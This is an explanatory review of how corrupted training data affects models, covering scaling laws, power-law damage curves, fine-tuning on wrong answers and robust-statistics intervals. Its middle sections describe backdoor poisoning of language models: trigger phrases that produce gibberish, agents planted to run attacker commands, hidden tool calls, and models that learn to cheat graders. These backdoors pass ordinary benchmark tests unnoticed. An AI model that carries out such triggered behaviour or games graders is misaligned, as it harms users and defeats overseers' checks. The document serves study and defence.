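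The increase of 0.72 in loss doubles perplexity, from about 18 to 36, though Peng and Jin call it modest. Even a model that had learned the corrupted data perfectly would do almost as badly. When half of the targets are random, such a model gives each plausible next token about half its true probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. So GPT-2 learned the language nearly as well as it would have from clean data, and nearly all of the increase comes from assigning probability to errors that clean text doesn't contain. A bigger model would do the same. Someone who knew ε could subtract the errors' share from each probability and remove most of the increase.

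The gradients show how random errors cancel. In a small test before training, the gradients of correct examples had an average similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The gradients of corrupted examples had a similarity of about zero, both to each other and to the correct ones. When half the examples were corrupted, the combined correct gradient was 3.0 times as large as the combined error in batches of four and 3.8 times as large in batches of eight. Sometimes the errors average out only if the batches are made larger. With a third of the targets wrong, training failed at the normal batch size and the team had to double it. With half wrong, they needed batches twelve times as large.

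### Data quality in a scaling law

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a term for quality. With N parameters, D training tokens and quality Q, their law is

loss = A/Nʰ + B/(Dᵇ·Qᵍ) + E

where Q is one minus the corruption rate and the other letters are constants. They trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. In each corrupted sample they swapped half of the tokens for random ones, and they counted the whole sample as corrupted. The table shows the loss on clean test text with clean training data, and how much corruption added to it, averaged over three runs.

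| Corrupted samples | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.40 | 3.82 | 3.58 |
| 10% | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 25% | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 50% | +0.30 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

All three curves are smooth, and the damage shrinks as the data grows, as the scale argument predicts. The fitted quality exponent g is 0.40 for web text and 0.17 for English-to-German translation. The formula depends on D and Q only through Dᵇ·Qᵍ, so corrupted data is worth as much as D·Q^(g/b) clean tokens. The amount of useful data therefore falls more slowly than quality only when g/b is below 1. Subramanyam and colleagues infer the slower fall from g being below 1, which gives the right conclusion for translation but not for web text. For web text b is also 0.40, so g/b is about 1, and a half-corrupted dataset is worth half as much as a clean one of the same size.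 The corrupted samples contribute nothing but do no further harm. For translation g/b is about 0.7, so a half-corrupted dataset is worth about 62% as much as a clean one.

The formula fits worst at 10 billion tokens and 50% corruption, the setting that matters most for the scale argument. It predicts an extra loss of 0.05 there, but the measured extra loss was 0.09. The damage shrinks with more data, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The experiments also used only one model size per task, so they can't show whether corruption harms larger models less.

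### A power law for small amounts of bad data

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, did vary model size, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in artificial conversations in which a fixed string of odd characters precedes a reply of random gibberish or, in a second set of runs, a reply in French. They measured only the damage to ordinary text. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same design and the same token budget. If Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, so that Δ = 0.1 means a 10% rise, the results approximately follow

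Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope a, and C sets its height.

The exponent a determines how much small amounts of contamination matter. Doubling the contamination multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ. The table shows the damage this law gives for smaller amounts, assuming that 10% contamination raises perplexity by 10%.

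| Exponent a | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.32% | 0.01% |

When a is below 1, the first traces of bad data do the most damage for their size, and partial cleaning helps little. Halving the contamination removes only 29% of the damage when a is 0.5. The curve has no sudden jump, but it doesn't meet the definition of graceful degradation because damage per unit of contamination grows without limit as ε approaches zero. When a is above 1, small amounts of contamination do very little damage, and halving the contamination removes 65% of the damage when a is 1.5.

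In simple cases, the rise in loss is proportional to the contamination rate ε or to its square, giving exponents of 1 and 2. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, but the bad data always has the first. A perfect learner of the mixture gives them probabilities of (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2, and its loss on clean text rises by about ε²/2, or 0.00005 at 1% contamination. If only one word is possible and the bad data has another, the loss rises by −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε, or 0.01 at 1%. GPT-2's random targets are close to this second case, since most random tokens are very unlikely in context. Replacing clean text with junk also gives an exponent of 1 at low levels, because losing 2% of the data raises the loss about twice as much as losing 1%.

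Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is normally 2 when the loss depends smoothly on ε and training has reached the best solution for clean data. A small move away from a smooth minimum raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the move. Their fitted exponents are not whole numbers, so real training must violate at least one of these conditions.

They propose that the cause is rare but informative examples. In their simplified model, the chance that an example is larger than u falls as u^(−q), and the learner clips everything above a limit τ. A higher limit preserves more of the rare signal but gives bad points more influence. When data is plentiful, clipping removes signal of order τ^(−(q−1)), and bad points shift each estimate by order ετ. The best τ makes these errors equal, and squaring them gives a loss of order ε^(2 − 2/q). When there are only a few examples per parameter,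 one bad example can dominate the estimate it affects. Bad points then add loss of order ετ² and clipping adds loss of order τ^(−q), so the best τ gives a loss of order ε^(q/(q + 2)).

With q = 4, these exponents are 1.5 and 0.67. Cutting contamination tenfold therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 32 when data is plentiful and 4.6 when it is scarce, and simulations of the simplified model match these predictions. These results give some support to relying on more data. But both formulas assume that someone has tuned τ to the true value of ε, and the less favourable exponent should apply once ε is small enough, however much data there is.

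In the real language models, both constants changed with model size and training time. At the end of each model's training budget, larger models had a higher a and a higher C. Compared with smaller models, they were therefore less sensitive to small doses relative to large doses, but not necessarily more robust overall. Suppose a small model has a = 0.8 and C = 1, and a large one has a = 1.2 and C = 2. At 1% contamination, perplexity rises by 2.5% for the small model and 0.8% for the large one. The increases are equal at about 18% contamination, and at 30% they are 38% for the small model and 47% for the large one.

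The fitted slope and height also drifted during training. Halder and colleagues explain this with a theory in which longer training first picks up more of the clean signal and later more of the poison's influence. The theory predicts that a starts near 1 in all models, then falls toward 0 in smaller models and rises to between 1 and 2 in larger ones. They say that several of its assumptions are untested. The drift is a practical problem when the contamination level is unknown, because a curve measured on one model halfway through training may not apply to a larger model, or to the same model at the end of training.

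### Results from fine-tuning and continued training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. Another language model graded the answers to about 100 test questions per field. In their summary, they write that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, which would contradict the view that models absorb ordinary errors. But in their results section, they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant, and their figures support this second description. The table shows the number of poor or dangerous answers per hundred from models fine-tuned on data with obvious errors.

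| Wrong training examples | Coding | Finance | Health | Law | Finance answers rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 6 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 2 |

The sharp loss at 10% appears only in the last column, where excellent answers in finance fall from 89 to 16. Bad data is an unlikely cause, since the number hardly changes between 10% and 50%. Fine-tuning itself, perhaps on shorter or plainer answers, is a more likely one. The team never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The other columns show little harm up to 25%, some at 50% and a collapse above that.

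After training on finance data with 90% subtle errors, the model also gave harmful answers to 39% of questions unrelated to finance, compared with 23% when the errors were obvious. At 50% errors or fewer, the rate was zero for both kinds of error.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied text that is trivial but not necessarily false. They continued the pretraining of four already trained models on posts from Twitter (now X), then gave them a short round of instruction training. They defined junk by either engagement or style. Under the engagement definition, junk was short, very popular posts, and the control data was long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Under the style definition, junk was posts that another language model classified as superficial or attention-seeking. For Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, they mixed junk and control posts in five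 proportions. The scores below are for hard school science questions, answered step by step, and for tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Science, engagement junk | Long texts, engagement junk | Science, style junk | Long texts, style junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
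| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Before the extra training, the model scored 77.2 on science questions and 93.9 on long-text tasks. With 20% junk, scores barely changed under either definition. With more engagement junk, science scores fell fairly steadily, and long-text scores dropped between 20% and 50%. With style junk, scores held steady up to 80% and fell only when no control data was left, so 20% control data seems to have been enough to protect the model.

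Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Training on only the control posts, which were long and unpopular, also lowered the science score by five points. And posts of fewer than 30 tokens are unusual training data for a model that must later handle long documents, so part of the damage under the engagement definition may come from length, although the team found that popularity was the better predictor overall. Further training on clean text and instructions repaired only some of the damage.

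### What explains the differences

The studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest. None shows ability collapsing when 10–25% of the data is bad in ordinary ways, and their curves differ mostly for four reasons.

Junk does much more harm when it replaces good data than when it is added on top. Mohri and colleagues and Peng and Jin kept the amount of good text constant and spent more computing time. The other experiments fixed the total, so every bad example displaced a good one. Under the scaling law with g/b equal to 1, adding an equal amount of junk doubles D and halves Q, so the predicted loss stays the same. If the junk instead replaces half of the data, the predicted loss is that of a clean dataset half the size. A firm whose reviews are 20% fake loses a fifth of its data if it collects a fixed number. If the fakes are extra, it loses only computing time, as long as its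 model is large enough and can recognise them.

Systematic errors are much harder to absorb than random ones because their gradients point in similar directions. If every wolf in a photo collection is labelled "husky", averaging over more examples only reinforces the mistake. Peng and Jin found that consistent mislabelling caused a catastrophic drop in an image classifier's accuracy, while random mislabelling did not. The wrong finance answers given to GPT-4o are also systematic, since most of them recommend some kind of carelessness.

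The same training errors can look harmless or severe depending on the measure. Peng and Jin trained two kinds of image model on data with random wrong labels, a classifier that names the object in a picture and a diffusion model that generates a picture of a named object. They scored the diffusion model by how often a separate classifier recognised the requested object. The last column is my benchmark for a model that copies the corrupted data perfectly, which is the clean score multiplied by the share of correct labels.

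| Wrong labels | Classifier | Generator | Clean generator score × share of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Most of the generator's decline, which Peng and Jin describe as catastrophic, follows from its task. A generator reproduces the mixture it learned from, so if half of the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, about half of the pictures it generates for "cat" will too. A classifier names only the most likely class, which is still the right one as long as the wrong labels are spread over many others. With enough data, the classifier's advantage becomes very large. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy was 73.8% with clean labels and 74.8% with half of them wrong, though the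 second model trained for twice as long. On a subset with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%.

The same distinction helps explain GPT-4o's curve. Ouyang and colleagues had the model give its most likely answer every time, so the effect of incorrect examples could stay hidden until they outnumbered correct ones. A loss or perplexity measure would probably have shown this effect much earlier.

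The stage of training matters because bad data late in training acts on a model that already works. Junk in pretraining mostly slows learning, while a few thousand consistent examples in fine-tuning can overwrite what the model knew. The control and junk sets that Xing and colleagues used held only about 1.2 million tokens each, a tiny fraction of what Llama 3 had already read, yet training on a set made up entirely of engagement junk lowered its science score by 20 points. The contamination level was close to zero across everything the model had ever seen but 100% in its latest training data, and the second figure was the one that mattered. A firm that updates an existing model every month has the same problem, because a bad month is a large share of a small dataset, however much clean text went into the original model.

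## The view that the share of corrupted data is the wrong measure

Large models can tolerate a good deal of bad data that was not designed to harm them. An attacker who plants a backdoor, however, chooses the data deliberately and wants accuracy on ordinary inputs to stay unchanged. Researchers who study these attacks therefore object to both axes of the degradation curve. They argue that accuracy on clean cases does not reflect the damage, and that the contamination level ε is a poor predictor of its extent.

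### Two curves for one predictor

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits after corrupting 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. They either gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label or planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to the chosen images and labelling them all "0". The table shows accuracy on clean images and, for the backdoor, how often a classifier labelled a marked digit "0". Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

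| Corrupted images | Logistic regression, random labels | Logistic regression, backdoor | Marked digits read as "0" | Random forest, random labels | Random forest, backdoor | Marked digits read as "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1% | 90.1% | – | 94.8% | 94.8% | – |
| 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

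Random labels lower logistic regression's accuracy by seven points, a decline most people would call graceful. The backdoor lowers it by a quarter of a point, although the classifier misclassifies almost every marked digit. Random labels barely affect the random forest, so anyone comparing degradation curves would choose it, but it is also the model that the backdoor controls completely.

The two curves separate because the bad data is concentrated in one kind of image. At 5% corruption, 400 of the 8,000 training images carried the square, and all 400 had a wrong label. The contamination level was therefore 0% among plain images and 100% among marked ones. A classifier that fits this data well is right on plain digits and wrong on marked ones.

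Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate both curves for a simple case. Each of two classes is a normal cluster whose centre lies S standard deviations from the boundary between them. The attacker takes a share ε of one class, moves those points by A standard deviations in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and gives them the other class's label. For a linear classifier, accuracy on clean points is Φ(S) plus a change of order ε². When ε is small, the share of triggered points that it misclassifies is about

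Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)), where e = εA²

With S = 2, the classifier gets 2.3% of triggered points wrong when there is no poisoning, 60% when e = 2 and 96% when e = 10, while its clean accuracy stays at 97.7%. The harm depends on ε only through the product εA², so ε alone doesn't determine it. An attacker who corrupts a hundredth as many points does the same damage with a trigger ten times as strong. For a model that also learns which features to use, as neural networks do, a trigger about three times as strong is enough.

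### A nearly constant number of documents

Earlier work on poisoning the pretraining of language models assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training text. Attacks would then get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase into each dataset, and trained every combination three times.

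With 250 corrupted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. When the phrase appeared, the perplexity of the model's text rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. With 100 documents, it didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In these results, attack success did not consistently rise with ε. A hundred poisoned documents, 0.0014% of the smallest model's data, failed, while 250 succeeded in the largest model at a ninth of that share. The models also picked up the behaviour after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had read far more clean text by then. In a second experiment, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the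 poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the trigger worked. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching behaviour, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The team also fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, rising by three or four between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They warn that other formulas would fit about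 as well.

*SilentCall* (2026) tests a more complicated behaviour, in which a model that can use software tools makes a hidden tool call when triggered. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, a model with 4 billion parameters never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and its frequency showed no steady trend with the poisoned share.

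The number of corrupted examples needed is nearly constant for one behaviour in one training setup, but it varies a lot between setups. It was 250 documents in one, 50 to 90 examples in another, and about 1,000 in a third. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, changing only the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example affects the model, moved the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Harder behaviours and later training

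It is less certain how far the result extends to behaviours that an attacker would want. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them further on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The team counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, which is more generous to the attacker than a single attempt. With one type of trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. With another type, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

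The team then reduced the poisoned share for this second type of trigger, with a single training run at each level. The success rate fell from 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% share corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as were enough for gibberish. Because the amount of clean data stayed the same, the share and number of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment can't show which caused the drop. But it does show that 250 documents are not always enough, and that for this behaviour the harm still depends on how much poison there is.

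The effect of model size counts against the argument for scale. Larger models tolerated junk better, but here they were worse at resisting a planted rule. Spare capacity may explain both results, since a large model could keep a rule that applies only after a trigger separate from ordinary text, as Mohri and colleagues think it does with junk.

Ordinary tests revealed none of this. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. When the trigger was absent, these poisoned models ran the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned model with its clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. In their fine-tuning experiments, a Llama model whose data included 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 scored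 75% on a test of easy science questions, while one fine-tuned on clean data alone scored 50%. This may be because the clean set contained only one kind of answer and the poisoned set was more varied.

Further clean training can weaken a backdoor, though slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text only, the trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data, even among models whose success rates all started near 100%. In fine-tuning, when the poisoned examples came first, a long run of clean examples eventually brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers sharply cut the rate of unwanted German, but this method requires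 knowing what the backdoor does.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the later clean training had almost no effect. The stronger trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. A firm that retrains its predictor every month therefore can't count on clean data in later months to undo the effects of a month of corrupted data.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

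If only the number of poisoned examples matters, adding clean data neither helps nor hurts. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it hurts. Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer everything in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the resulting lists, which contained no German, and asked it everyday questions.

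After training on 5,000 such lists, the model never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With these added, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. The table gives results for several mixtures, averaged over three runs except in the last row.

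| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Share poisoned | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | at most 4.0% in any run |

In a training set of 30,000 lists, German replies rose with the poisoned share up to 30% and then fell back to zero. In a repeat with newly generated data, the peak was at 35% poisoned, and only 36.7% of replies were in German at 30% poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain. Longer training doesn't explain the rise, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German replies.

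The effect also appears without a second model. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 requests for the name of a bird, again with the name Michael in them, and each answer was one of 208 names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. Adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised the share of replies in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. (Another model did the judging, and it was lenient: when the team read a sample of the replies it had counted in a parallel experiment, they found a coherent 19th-century persona in only about half.)

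A third experiment used examples of a model cheating on simple tasks under a standing instruction that explicitly asked it to satisfy only the grader. Developers add such instructions so that the model associates cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. Clarke and colleagues measured how often the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions under the same instruction. The rate was 4.3% before training and 6.7% after training on cheating examples alone. With 80% clean examples in the mix, it was 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary instruction. These figures come from the worst point in each run, which inflates them slightly.

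A small image classifier gives the clearest example of how average error can mislead. Its training set contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and labelled "7", and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier classified 9.8% of marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7". It also classified 83.5% of unmarked digits from 0 to 4 as "7", which any ordinary test would catch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits from 0 to 4 removed that failure. But the classifier then classified 60.5% of marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7", although no image of those digits had been mislabelled. All runs had the same number of training steps, so each mislabelled image appeared about 8 times in training with the clean images added, against 38 times without them.

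The kind of clean data matters. Replacing the clean number lists with general questions and answers kept German replies at 0%, and adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s to the digit data slightly lowered the error on marked digits. In the cheating experiment, four unrelated datasets gave rates between 6.0% and 9.7%. This may be why Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, since most of a general training set is very different from the poisoned examples.

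### A regression explanation

Every poisoned list has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Either could explain why the trait is there, and the poisoned lists alone can't settle which. Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large weights. Let t be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger, on a scale where the teacher's full trait is 1. With m poisoned and n clean examples, the student minimises

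m(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n)·t² + c·g²

The first term requires t and g to add up to about 1 on poisoned examples. The constants a and c are the penalties on the two explanations, and a is much smaller than c because a network represents a whole type of task more strongly than a single name. The clean examples contribute q·n·t², which penalizes the task as an explanation because these examples contain the task without the trait. Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.

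Setting the derivatives to zero gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q·n))

Everyday questions may contain the trigger, but they don't contain the number task, so only g affects the answers. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, and 5,000 poisoned examples, g changes as follows.

| Clean examples | g, attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
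| 100,000 | 76% |

Without clean data, the student attributes 96% of the trait to the task, so it answers Michael's everyday questions in English. Clean data is evidence against that explanation and leads the student to attribute more of the trait to the name. The formula also gives a ceiling of 1/(1 + c/m), here 77%, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 200 poisoned examples, the ceiling is 12% however much clean data there is, which fits the finding that 400 poisoned lists were too few. With unrelated data, q is 0 and g stays at 3%.

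Measurements inside the network are consistent with this account. Telling the original model to answer in German shifted its internal state by 736 units in a particular direction. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted it 100 units in that direction for questions mentioning Michael and 51 units for other questions. Training on the mixture shifted it 600 units for questions mentioning Michael and hardly at all for other questions.

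The formula fits the details less well. When the total is fixed, it puts the peak at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for clean data as similar as these lists, but the measured peak was at 30% to 35%. It also implies that poisoned data alone never works, but Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, began answering Michael in German after about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, and did so every time after 200,000. The language-model experiments covered only these two models, and almost all used a fine-tuning method that changes a small set of added weights. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

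### Average error and triggered behaviour

A tolerance stated as a percentage can be far too loose for graceful degradation. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a limit of 0.1% allows about 155,000 planted documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, more than 600 times the 250 they needed for their backdoor. Reducing contamination tenfold reduces untargeted damage, by an amount that depends on the exponent in Halder and colleagues' power law, but a cut from 2,500 documents to 250 leaves the backdoor in place. Checking random samples doesn't help much either. An expert would have to read about 1.9 million documents from that dataset to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 250.

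A second consequence is that testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can fail. A firm might train a trial model on a new supplier's batch alone and accept the data if nothing odd happens. In the experiments with number lists, this test would find nothing, but the merged dataset would carry a backdoor.

When the size of the training set was fixed, German replies rose with the poisoned share below 30% contamination, where most real datasets lie. The curve fell only at higher levels, which few people would meet. This fall doesn't contradict the worst-case theory. In Huber's model, an adversary with a larger share can always make part of it look like clean data, so the worst case can't improve as the share grows. The measured curve fell because the poisoned examples stayed the same in kind while their share rose. Someone who measures only one kind of bad data can therefore be badly wrong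 in assuming that the highest level is the hardest test.

People who ask for a smooth decline can reply, with good reason, that their guarantees concern average error on clean cases, which these attacks leave unchanged. The learner of Ben-David and colleagues, for example, estimates the probability of any event to within about 2ε when data is plentiful. Suppose the corrupted share ε is 0.00016% and consists entirely of a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A learner that copies the mixture perfectly gives that combination a probability of 0.00016%, though its true probability is zero. This error is well within the guarantee, yet the learner produces gibberish after the phrase every time. The failure doesn't show up in the average because the phrase almost never occurs by chance, but an attacker can type it deliberately.

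On this reading, one requirement limits how fast average error may grow with contamination, and a separate one limits what a predictor may do on inputs that an opponent chooses. Khan and Abusager's random forest meets the first and fails the second. A filter that caught every planted document but let careless labelling through would meet only the second. The reply is right about what the guarantees cover, but it implies that a predictor with an excellent degradation curve may be unsafe wherever strangers can supply both training data and inputs.

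The second requirement is hard to state in terms of ε. Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee clean data at this scale, and instead recommend controls on what an agent does. These include giving it few permissions and screening its commands before they run, or asking a person to approve the risky ones first. Such controls work the same way whether the training data held 250 planted documents or none.

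## What not knowing the level costs

Researchers who build methods that don't need the contamination level ε disagree with those who estimate ε about how much a user loses by not knowing it. The loss is small if the user only needs an estimate. Lepski's method multiplies the error bound by about 3, and the median loses nothing on one-dimensional data. The loss is much larger if the user also needs a confidence interval.

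The usual way to express that uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a rule that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. For 10,000 points whose clean part is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average plus or minus 0.02 is a valid interval if the user knows that every point is clean. If the user knows that 5% are bad, the median plus or minus 0.09 is valid. Of that 0.09, 0.066 covers the largest shift that 5% bad points can cause, and the rest covers chance. A user who doesn't know ε gets the same median with the same error, but can't calculate the width of this interval because the formula contains ε. The error bound for Lepski's method also contains ε.

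### How long a valid interval has to be

Luo and Gao proved how short an interval for the mean of normal data can be in Huber's model. For a user who knows ε, the best length is of order

1/√n + ε

For a user who knows only that ε lies between 0 and 5%, it is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

With 10,000 points and no contamination, these orders are 0.01 and about 0.33. Halving the first takes four times as much data, while halving the second requires quadrupling log n, which means increasing n from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. The user gets the wider interval even on perfectly clean data, because it must also be valid if the data is contaminated.

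Both orders leave out constants, which matter a lot here. A user who simply assumes the worst case of 5% gets an interval 0.18 long, shorter than 0.33. Luo and Gao also give a more informative formula, which includes the highest contamination level the user considers possible, ε_max:

1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e))

On clean data the last term is zero, and the table shows what the other two come to. The figures still omit constants, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

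| Highest level considered possible | 10,000 clean points | 1 million clean points | 100 million clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0019 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 0.019 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| 5% | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Lowering the cap on contamination can shorten the interval more than collecting data does. A user with a million points and a cap of 5% could collect 99 million more and shorten the interval by about a quarter. If an expert instead checked 299 random points and found no errors, the user could be 95% confident that contamination is below 1%, and the interval would shrink by about 70%. The 5% chance that the new cap is wrong adds to the 5% chance that the interval misses. The interval has the same order of length as it would if ε were known exactly when the cap is within about 1/√n of the true level, or when ε is known to within a factor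 of two.

### Why a contaminated sample can look clean

Suppose a million points look like a sample from N(0,1). They could all be clean, with a true mean of 0. Or the true mean could be 0.02, with 5% of the points coming from a Q that disguises the shift. For a perfect disguise, Q would need the density

20φ(x) − 19φ(x − 0.02)

where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive for every x below about 2.575 and slightly negative above it, and no distribution has a negative density. The best an adversary can do is to follow the formula up to 2.575 and put no bad points beyond it.

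Only a tiny surplus remains in the right tail. On average, a clean sample of a million has 5,017 points above 2.575 and the disguised one has 5,049, but chance moves such a count by about 71. Nobody can reliably tell the two samples apart, so any interval that is valid up to 5% contamination must include both 0 and 0.02. If the user knew the data was clean, the interval could end at 0.002.

Ruling out a mean of 0.02 takes on the order of ten million points. Ruling out 0.01 takes trillions, because contamination can then disguise the shift out to 5.1 standard deviations, and only about one point in seven million in a clean sample lies beyond that. The theorem contains logarithms because a smaller shift can be detected only further out in the tail, where points are exponentially rarer.

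The median avoids the problem because it is about 0 under both explanations. That is right in one case and off by 0.02 in the other, well within the error that 5% contamination allows. Luo and Gao prove that the link to testing holds in both directions. A short valid interval gives a test that separates one mean at the maximum contamination from a nearby mean at the actual level, so no short interval exists where no such test does. Conversely, a family of such tests gives a valid interval.

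### An interval built from quantiles

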